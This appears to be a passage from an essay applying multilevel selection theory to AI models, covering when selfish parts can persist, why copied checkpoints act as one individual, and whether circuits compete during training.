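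Some conflict can remain, because selection has trouble detecting small differences. *Selection As Noisy Channel* puts the usual boundary at about 1/N, where N is the effective size of the population. Below that, chance matters more than fitness. Suppose a part gains an advantage s over other parts, and this costs its group r × s. Selfish behaviour can spread and last if

1/N(parts) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N(groups))

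With 10,000 parts, 100 groups and r = 1, this covers advantages between 0.01% and 1%. Random variation among the parts outweighs smaller advantages, while larger ones do enough harm for selection among the groups to remove them.

Copying a whole checkpoint makes s zero for every part, so the parts never had to evolve ways to suppress cheats. The checkpoint therefore already counts as one individual for the purposes of the coalition argument, but its parts have not become adapted to one another's survival in the process. The argument is more relevant to adapters and experts that developers copy separately, because s can then be greater than zero.

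It also suggests that parts whose individual effects are too small for selection to act on might benefit from working through a shared hub, the way many chemical pathways in a cell connect to one central cycle. This idea is less convincing for neural networks, because training calculates a separate adjustment for every weight, however small its effect.

Circuits may nevertheless compete during training. *Selection As Noisy Channel* suggests that several circuits can develop for the same job, and that the ones that generalize poorly lose out as the model sees more data. It cites a 2024 study by Ahuja and colleagues, who found this in language models trained on artificial grammars. This would be selection among the parts of a single model, before developers had chosen anything. Each circuit's success would depend on its own effects, and selection would favor the circuits that better predicted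 new data.
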